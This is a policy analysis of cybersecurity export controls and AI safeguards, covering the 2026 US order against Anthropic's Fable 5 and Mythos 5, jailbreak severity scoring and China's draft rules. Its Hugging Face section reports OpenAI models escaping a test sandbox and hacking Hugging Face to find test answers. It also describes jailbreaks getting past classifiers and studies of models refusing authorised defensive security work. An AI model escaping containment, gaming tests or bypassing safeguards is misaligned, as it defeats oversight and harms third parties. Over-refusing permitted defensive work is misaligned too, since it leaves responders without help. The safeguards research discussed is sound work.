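The EU's 2021 regulation keeps the Wassenaar list but adds a "catch-all" for unlisted surveillance products, based on the harm that a sale may do. Under the text quoted by the National Law Review, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities say that a product may be intended for "internal repression" or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The rule also applies if the exporter's own checks show such an intention. Governments must consider the destination's human-rights record, and the European Commission must publish yearly figures.

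The US and EU rules would both restrict a company that knowingly sells spyware for use against dissidents, but for different reasons. The US test is whether the computer's owner has consented. Neither a court-approved wiretap nor a secret police operation has that consent, so both would need a licence. The EU test distinguishes between the two, but it requires exporters and officials to predict how a foreign government will behave. Neither test would have much effect on the analyst in Boston, whose colleague does not intend to break into computers or repress anyone.

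A catch-all also avoids a weakness of lists, which leave new products uncontrolled until the members agree to add them. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, sees it as a way to target exports of truly dual-use tools without listing them all. Human Rights Watch (2021) was less satisfied. Campaigners had asked for a transparent way to update the list and for a power to refuse licences for unlisted items on human-rights grounds, but got neither. In effect, all member states would have to agree before a newly proposed technology was controlled.

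### Evidence of effect

Most of the evidence that the controls discouraged research consists of predictions. The US draft of 2015 never took effect, so it cannot have blocked anyone directly, though some companies may have changed their plans in case it did. The later rule drew only 12 comments, compared with almost 300 for the draft, which suggests that the revisions dealt with most of the industry's fears. The commenter who warned about bug bounties was also making a prediction. A better test would compare European researchers, who worked under the unrevised controls from 2015, with Americans, who did not. If the wording was as harmful as its critics said, Europeans should have shared fewer findings across borders in those years.

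The official cost estimate is not much better. The bureau expected the rule to produce 170 extra licence applications a year. It allowed 29.6 minutes for each at $30 an hour, which comes to about $2,520 a year for the whole country. One commenter called this a gross underestimate but supplied no other figure. The estimate was surely too low, because it covers filling in the form but not the time lawyers and engineers spend working out whether they need a licence. Fifty of the 170 applications were also little more than an assumption, since no export records existed for categories the rule had just created.

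The evidence on licences is better for Europe. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records 320 applications to export surveillance products in 2024. Governments approved 293 and refused 13, or about 4% of the decisions. In 2023 they approved 330 and refused 20, or nearly 6%. According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, only 18 of the 2024 applications were for intrusion software, while 233 were for telecommunications interception systems.

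The low refusal rate does not show whether the controls work, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply, and some of the approved sales were presumably to police forces that answer to courts. Details of individual sales are also hard to get. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for their licensing records, and many refused or answered only in part, citing trade secrets or national security. The records it did obtain included exports of surveillance technology to two governments with long records of abuse, from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. The organisation concluded that member states routinely license such sales. Its findings cover surveillance technology in general, so they are better evidence about how willing governments are to refuse a sale than about the intrusion software control in particular.

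Spyware sales continued after 2013, but there appears to be no reliable public count that would show whether they fell. In July 2021, journalists reported that governments had used Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group, against dozens of reporters and activists. Israel is outside Wassenaar, but Hinck notes that its law automatically adopts the Wassenaar controls. The controls require exporters to get a licence, so they prevent a sale only if the government refuses to grant one.

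*An Umbrella in a Hurricane* (Pyetranker, 2015) had predicted much of this. Wassenaar cannot punish a member that ignores the list, and no rule prevents one member from approving a sale that another has refused. Software is also easy to move, and the states that license it often want the business or the spyware. Controls on strong encryption had already failed for similar reasons in the 1990s. The FBI investigated the creator of one encryption program for three years over its export, and by 2000 the United States and the EU had dropped most of the restrictions.

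Human Rights Watch accepts that the 2013 controls have had little power to restrict sales, but still calls them an important first step. That judgement is fair, because before 2013 the Wassenaar list had no specific entry for such spyware, and many European exporters needed no permission to sell it. Now a government has to authorise the sale, and campaigners can ask for the record, as they did in Bulgaria and Poland. Human Rights Watch wants the rules to require stricter checks and fuller publication, and the Commission's review of the regulation, due to begin by September 2026, was a chance to add both. Its case for controls never depended on treating researchers' tools as weapons, so the 2017 exemptions did little to weaken it.

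### Exempting people and purposes

The revisions of 2017 to 2022 did not change the definition of intrusion software. After four years of argument, nobody had found wording that would separate a spy's code from a defender's, and the negotiators mostly stopped looking for it. Instead, they exempted certain activities based on the sender's purpose and the recipient. For example, an analyst needs no licence to send notes on an attack to the maker of the attacked software so that it can be fixed, but may need one to send the same notes to someone not involved in the fix.

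This works very well for reporting flaws, because the researcher nearly always knows who the maker is and why the maker needs the details. It works less well for open-ended research, since researchers also share information about vulnerabilities with no particular repair in mind, as one commenter told the US government. The bureau also received a request to exempt routine sharing of exploits for security purposes. It declined to change the rule, saying that far fewer exchanges needed a licence than the commenters believed.

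An analyst needs a licence to send detailed notes to one private researcher in China for general study. Because published material is exempt, the analyst can instead post the notes without permission on a public website, where that researcher and any attacker can read them.

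## The 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US rules on intrusion software do not cover services, so a company may generally let people abroad use a program that stays on its own servers. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its new AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The order lasted 18 days. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published the categories it uses to decide which hacking requests Fable blocks, along with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

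### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Classifiers blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests to Fable, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

This design depended heavily on the classifiers, because Anthropic considered Mythos better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

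According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned at launch that someone probably would eventually.

### From the order to its withdrawal

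The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access without a licence. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

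Access returned in two steps. On 26 June a second letter from the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

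For the last few days of June, approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the version with more. Officials apparently had more trust in a list of known users than in classifiers.

Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments.

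### Whether using a model is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the June order in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

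Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order applied far beyond those countries, requiring a licence for anyone in the world who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

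The order also applied inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Some Anthropic employees therefore lost access to a model they might have helped repair.

Lawyers disagreed about whether using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote use, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

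Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares Fable with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. Showing controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States can be a deemed export, but handing over object code is not, even though a determined person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A Fable user gets even less, since the weights and code stay on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only the answers.

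The government's best reply may be that rivals could use distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. But the object-code rule already allows a similar risk, and the bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release of technology.

A narrower theory focuses on what the model writes. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that some answers could meet that definition, such as those that help someone build an attack tool. Controlling such answers would be sensible, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer. Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework plausible and thought weights fit it most clearly. A control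 on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have barred many of Anthropic's foreign researchers.

On 23 June a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada asked a federal court to strike the order down. The controls ended a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

### The government's case

Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger, so the government's reasons are known mostly from officials' later remarks and press reports. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

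Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak gave users "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official similarly said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

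Officials may also have worried about Chinese access to Mythos, which Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) mentions as a reported concern. But the claim that a China-linked group had gained access rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions from a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that also tested Kimi K3. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not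 require them to.

The government has not published an evaluation from before 12 June, so it is hard to judge whether officials had evidence of a serious weakness or only a worrying report about a new model. Their fear had some basis, since Anthropic itself had said that the underlying model would appeal strongly to attackers.

### Anthropic's reply

In its first statement, Anthropic described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

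Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also found that every model it tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, attackers could already have obtained what these particular answers contained elsewhere.

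This is good evidence about the answers in the report but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because a technique that exposes easy flaws might also expose hard ones. Retesting the easy ones on other models cannot rule that out. Anthropic said the technique had revealed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not publish the tests behind that statement or say how many attempts the other models needed.

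Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it acknowledged that the classifier would interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. If 1% of attempts still got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But Anthropic says the few replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

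According to Anthropic, the main public source for this assessment, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their view of the old safeguards is awkward for the Commerce Department, which had restricted the model while those safeguards were in place.

### Critics of the order and of both sides

Security specialists were the first to object in large numbers. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter that soon had nearly 150 signatures. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* summarises the letter's argument that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories regarded what Amazon's researchers had obtained as ordinary defensive work. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they also complained that the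 order had taken the best models away from defenders.

Those two complaints are somewhat at odds. If other models are nearly as good, attackers gain little from Fable, but defenders also lose little without it. The letter is more convincing about disruption, because companies had already built Fable into their work and had no warning that it would disappear on a Friday evening.

Other critics objected mainly to the method. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials had a safety concern and used the only legal tool available, which happened to be aimed at foreigners. It rejects the view, common among European politicians, that Washington had used a "kill switch" against Europe. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

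Political conflict between the government and Anthropic makes the reasons for the export order harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But that same month, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so its worries were not confined to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed without receiving an order.

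Anthropic's position was also somewhat awkward. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside testing and with protection against arbitrary decisions. The June order had no such protection. But if Sacks is right that Anthropic declined a request to fix or withdraw Fable, the company was relying on its own judgement of the risk, which outside testing is meant to replace. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* concludes that outsiders can hardly tell which side was right.

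### Added risk or any risk

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a disagreement that would remain even if both sides accepted the same facts. They disagree about whether a government should restrict a model only when it adds to what an adversary could already do, or whenever it has a dangerous ability, regardless of what else is available.

Anthropic based its argument on marginal risk. Restricting one model achieves little if a dozen others find the same flaws, and it deprives American firms and their allies of a useful product. The case for the broader test is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of marginal risk may get it too late. The broader test is also much easier to apply, because officials don't need up-to-date knowledge of every competing model, but nearly every leading model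 would fail it.

The irreversibility argument is much stronger for published weights than for Fable, because Anthropic could switch Fable off and did so within hours. It could not recall exploits that users had already obtained, so the case for acting quickly depended on how much additional harm such answers could do.

A published standard would help more than choosing between the two tests. CAISI already evaluates leading models before release, but Hoefer points out that no public rule sets out which results lead to which restrictions. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Kessler has since told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the scheme, which makes it less voluntary than it was at first.

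### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
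| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already can | Allow many requests but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, reading security logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection. It bans them because they help attackers far more. The high-risk category covers the kind of everyday professional work that vetted access is meant for.

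The malware analyst in Boston could use Fable to understand the malware, which is benign use, but getting its help with the script that produces variants would probably count as modifying malware, which is prohibited.

Anthropic sorts vulnerability finding into two categories, depending on what other models can do. This turns the added-risk test into a product rule, which is hard to apply because a classifier has to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find, perhaps before the model has found it. The right category also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, so Anthropic has to keep updating the rule even if its own model stays the same.

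### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a classifier that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would miss some dangerous ones that are less obvious. Anthropic calls this extra zone the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous ones score at least 70, and Anthropic blocks everything above 40. The margin runs from 40 to 70. Now suppose a jailbreak disguises requests and lowers their scores by 20 points. A dangerous request drops from 75 to 55 and is still blocked, while a fairly harmless one drops from 50 to 30 and gets through. The jailbreak has worked, but only on requests that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. With a threshold of 60, the same disguise would have let the dangerous request through.

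These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Anthropic interprets Amazon's finding. In its view, the researchers got into the margin but not past it. That explains how the company could call the finding minor while accepting that they had bypassed a safeguard. Outsiders who see Fable do something it should have refused therefore cannot tell how serious the failure is unless they know where the margin ends.

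The safety margin means that Fable turns away some harmless requests, and Anthropic has not published how many. The company can reduce such a margin later. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes adjusting the separate biology classifier so that it blocks far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Software companies can rate a vulnerability on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to decide how urgently to fix it. No similar scale existed for jailbreaks in June, so Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to rate how serious the finding was. Anthropic wrote a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Glasswing partners including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

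The level depends on scores along four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do it | Work at an expert's level, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
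| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The rater adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Raters may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. They might raise it if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or if it combines dangerously with another.

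Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in logging software that many Java programs use. If a jailbroken model had identified the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have rated as severe. If the technique worked only on that flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth. Raters could still have raised the level, because a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is dangerous even if the method is narrow.

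If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore rates CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. The only difference between the two cases is the tools available to everyone else.

The baseline can move quickly. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that, in a test of exploit writing, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and the open-weight GLM-5.3 in 50. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. A jailbreak that gave attackers a model as good as Mythos Preview would have been a large gain in June, but by September anyone could download something close to it. The jailbreak's score would fall even though the world had become more dangerous. The scale therefore measures how urgent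 it is to fix a jailbreak, and would be a poor guide to total risk.

It also assumes Anthropic's position in the June dispute. Since weaker models matched every result in Amazon's report, the capability gain would presumably be close to zero, and so would the rating. A government that cares about any dangerous ability, even one that other models share, would not accept that conclusion. Even someone who accepts the added-risk test should be careful with the first axis, because researchers often demonstrate a jailbreak on old flaws, where they can check the answer. A technique demonstrated only on Log4Shell might also work on new flaws, so raters would need to try it on flaws that other models cannot find before giving it a zero.

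Scores on the discoverability axis need similar caution. A jailbreak scores zero if it is hard to find or if its finder keeps it confidential, but someone else may discover it independently, as happens with software flaws. Anthropic accepts jailbreaks of Fable through a programme on HackerOne, a site where companies receive security reports. Duplicate submissions would give Anthropic some idea of how often people find the same jailbreak independently.

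### Who benefits from a published boundary

Defenders gain most from the four categories. A hospital's security team can see that Fable should help it read logs but will probably refuse to write an exploit, so it can arrange another tool or apply for vetted access before an emergency. Researchers can tell whether a surprising answer is a jailbreak worth reporting. Users can also object to specific choices, which is hard when a company says only that it blocks harmful requests.

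Attackers learn less from the list, which names activities but not methods, much like the lists of rules behind Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier. Most criminals will already expect Fable to refuse to write ransomware. The most useful hint is probably the list of permitted work, since an attacker can try to make a forbidden request look like debugging or incident response. But users already know when Fable blocks them, so a patient attacker could work out much of the boundary by trial and error, though Anthropic can watch for accounts that do this. Anthropic did not publish exact thresholds or examples of near misses, which would save attackers that effort.

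The company has also reserved the right to change the categories. That makes an old list less useful to attackers, but defenders cannot rely on it for long either.

### China's draft controls

Four months later, on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed a different boundary in a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code, and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Like Anthropic, they treat writing malware as worse than looking for vulnerabilities.

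The draft covers the transfer of technology abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would apply to a restricted model installed overseas but not to one that foreigners use through a website, an app or an API. It would exempt technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper. The table compares the draft with the June order.

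| Situation | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Someone abroad uses the model on the developer's servers | Licence | No control |
| The developer installs a private copy on a customer's servers abroad | Licence | Control, if the model contains a listed technology |
| Someone abroad downloads weights that are already public | Did not arise, since both models were closed | No control |

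China applies its control at the point where release becomes hard to reverse. For the same reason, it exempts public technology, much as the US rules on intrusion software exempt published material. Requiring a license to export a file that anyone can already download would burden honest companies without stopping anyone from getting the file.

The draft rules leave two large gaps. Foreign attackers could still use a Chinese model over the internet, and the government tests of Kimi K3 suggest that its safeguards would not hinder them. The draft also exempts models that are already public, including GLM-5.3, one of the most capable hacking models that anyone can download. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within three weeks of the draft, while the ministries were still collecting comments. If the final rules exempt every model that is public on the day they take effect, developers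 have a reason to publish before then.

Officials will also have to decide when a general model contains a listed technology. A model that writes good software can usually also find software flaws and write some malicious code, so a strict reading of the list could cover most leading Chinese models. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that open-source releases will get simpler licences. This suggests that officials will read the list less strictly, but the government can still refuse to grant the simpler licences.

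The Chinese government wants to prevent misuse, protect technology it considers important in its rivalry with the United States, and let companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek keep selling services abroad. The exemption for remote use fits the commercial aim, but it may not last. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, which would bring China's policy much closer to the US order of June.

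## The Hugging Face intrusion: when safeguards blocked the defenders

On 1 July 2026 Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with classifiers that it knew would block some harmless requests. Less than two weeks later, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When its security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work.

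### The break-in

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The disclosure described an attack that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

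Five days later OpenAI announced that a group of its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can write exploits (OpenAI, 2026). To measure their maximum capability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and had switched off the classifiers that screen customers' requests. The models escaped their isolated test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

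In a later technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model it never meant to release, and says GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion, investigated it and published its account. OpenAI acknowledges that some earlier signs could have prompted a faster response.

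### The investigation

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in. The team then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It needed a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, and a way to separate real damage from decoys.

The team first sent the material, which included large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked it. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

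That is the company's own estimate, and it compares AI with work by hand. It shows that a model that would process the log was far more useful than one that wouldn't, but not that GLM-5.2 was better than the commercial models would have been. Running the model locally also protected privacy, because the log, which referred to stolen credentials, stayed on Hugging Face's systems.

According to an article by Rob T. Lee, a former research chief at the security training organisation SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Even with the analysis, the team could not distinguish real rootkits from the pieces of test code that the intruding agents had left behind.

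Hugging Face did not name the models that had blocked its work. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news article, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Fortune (2026) reported that the switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits when people use them, but it wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

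### Why text alone cannot identify a responder

An attacker whose break-in failed and a responder at the target company might both give an AI model the log of the attempt and ask what happened at each step. A classifier cannot determine from the text who owns the machines or what the user will do with the answer. The responder can add a sentence explaining the situation, but the attacker could write the same explanation.

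The classifier could still let both requests through if the answer would help a defender much more than an attacker. Anthropic takes this view in its published categories for Fable, which count log analysis and incident response as benign. It says blocks on such work are probably false positives from the safety margin. So if Fable was one of the models that blocked Hugging Face, the classifier stopped work that the written policy allowed.

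Safeguards may block defenders because of what the log contains. Anthropic's list of prohibited uses includes malware, hidden channels for controlling hijacked machines, and data theft, and a record of a serious intrusion may contain examples of all three. A classifier trained to recognise them can easily react to the log's contents when it should be judging what the user wants done with the log.

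The size of the job makes a block more likely. As a rough example, suppose an AI agent reads 17,000 events in 170 batches of 100, and each batch has an independent 1% chance of triggering a block. The chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁰, or about 82%. In practice, the blocks would probably fall on the batches with the most attack code, which are the ones the responders most need to understand.

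### Refusals of real defensive work

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models turn away legitimate security work. They used 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore authorised. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rate varied greatly with the task:

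| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | None |

The last row seems to conflict with Hugging Face's experience of analysing a log, evidently because the material submitted matters more than the name of the task. The students' questions about logs contained few words associated with attacks, whereas Hugging Face was submitting the attack commands themselves. The study also tested models that had learned to refuse, and a separate classifier in front of a model may behave differently.

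The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from different features of the requests and scored each attempt on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical summary of a request's meaning scored 0.827, while those based on the presence of attack words and claims of authorisation scored only 0.572. The models seem to have learned to avoid requests that are close in meaning to attacks, rather than just particular words, and defenders have to make such requests in their work.

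Most surprisingly, the models were more likely to refuse students who said that they were on the defending team or that the competition was authorised (21.8% of the time) than students who said neither (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because attackers often make them too.

Students may also have mentioned their authorisation mainly when a request was delicate. To check this, the researchers removed the claims of authorisation and tried again, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This supports their explanation, but they appear to have retried the refused requests, some of which might have succeeded the second time without any change. The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack words and a claim of authorisation, is even weaker evidence, because the paper's other percentages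 imply that there were only about ten such requests.

The researchers also counted refusals generously. They searched for typical phrases and included vague answers that avoided useful detail. Even so, Saebo and colleagues also found that closed models newer than those of 2024 frequently refused safe security requests. In June 2026, CSO, a trade publication for security managers, reported that Lee's routine incident-response and forensic tasks had set off Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the safeguards were set off in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average covers all Fable users, most of whom never ask it to examine an attack.

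Attackers may run into fewer blocks than the people investigating them. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* examines files from a server that an intruder used to attack companies, mostly with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. More than 1,000 of the intruder's sessions triggered about ten policy blocks, but the safeguards repeatedly blocked the analysts when they tried to build a tool for studying the logs. The logs cover only one intruder, and some sessions may have been harmless. The contrast is still plausible, because an attacker can work through many ordinary-looking steps, while an investigator submits the whole attack at once.

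### Judging requests by their content

Five months before the intrusion, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to better separate requests a model should refuse from those it should answer. The paper objects to rules that ban whole topics and rules that rely on what users say they intend. Most of the team worked at Irregular, the security company that also evaluated Kimi K3.

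The main example is a request to collect password files from a company's cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request with one introduction but complied when the introduction was changed, although the requested actions were identical. Under this approach, the developer should disregard the introduction, because people can easily lie about their intentions, and weigh how much the requested technical work would help attackers against how much it would help defenders.

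Experts developed the framework's five dimensions by rating many requests, looking for pairs that seemed similar but deserved different treatment, and revising the definitions until the requests in each pair received different ratings. The last column of the table applies the dimensions to Hugging Face's request. Those ratings are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Dimension | What it measures | Reconstructing an attack from its log |
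|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Minimal, since the attack has already happened |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do if completed | Low, or medium while stolen credentials still work |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the model supplies | Moderate to high |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | High |
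| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | High |

Technical complexity is a reason both to refuse and to allow a request, because the model's expertise makes a novice attacker more dangerous and a novice defender more effective. The other dimensions clearly favour allowing Hugging Face's request. The result would be different if the user also wanted a working exploit based on the log, because the model would then be doing the main technical work of a new attack.

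Linder and colleagues do not say where a developer should set the boundary, since that depends on how much risk it will accept. They describe the ratings as expert judgement, not objective measurement. A more serious limitation is that an attacker can split an attack into small requests, each of which contributes little. They cite GTG-1002, an attack Anthropic reported in 2025, as an example, and recommend extra controls that track a user's activity across many requests. The captured sessions that OALABS Research studied also suggest that judging requests one at a time is not enough.

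Campbell and colleagues want models to take a user's authorisation into account, while Linder and colleagues want them to disregard what users say about their purpose. These aims are compatible if proof of authorisation comes from outside the conversation, such as from an account whose owner the provider has already checked. The content of a request is then enough to decide the easy cases, and identity matters only where the answer would really help an attacker.

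### Verified accounts, local models and narrower classifiers

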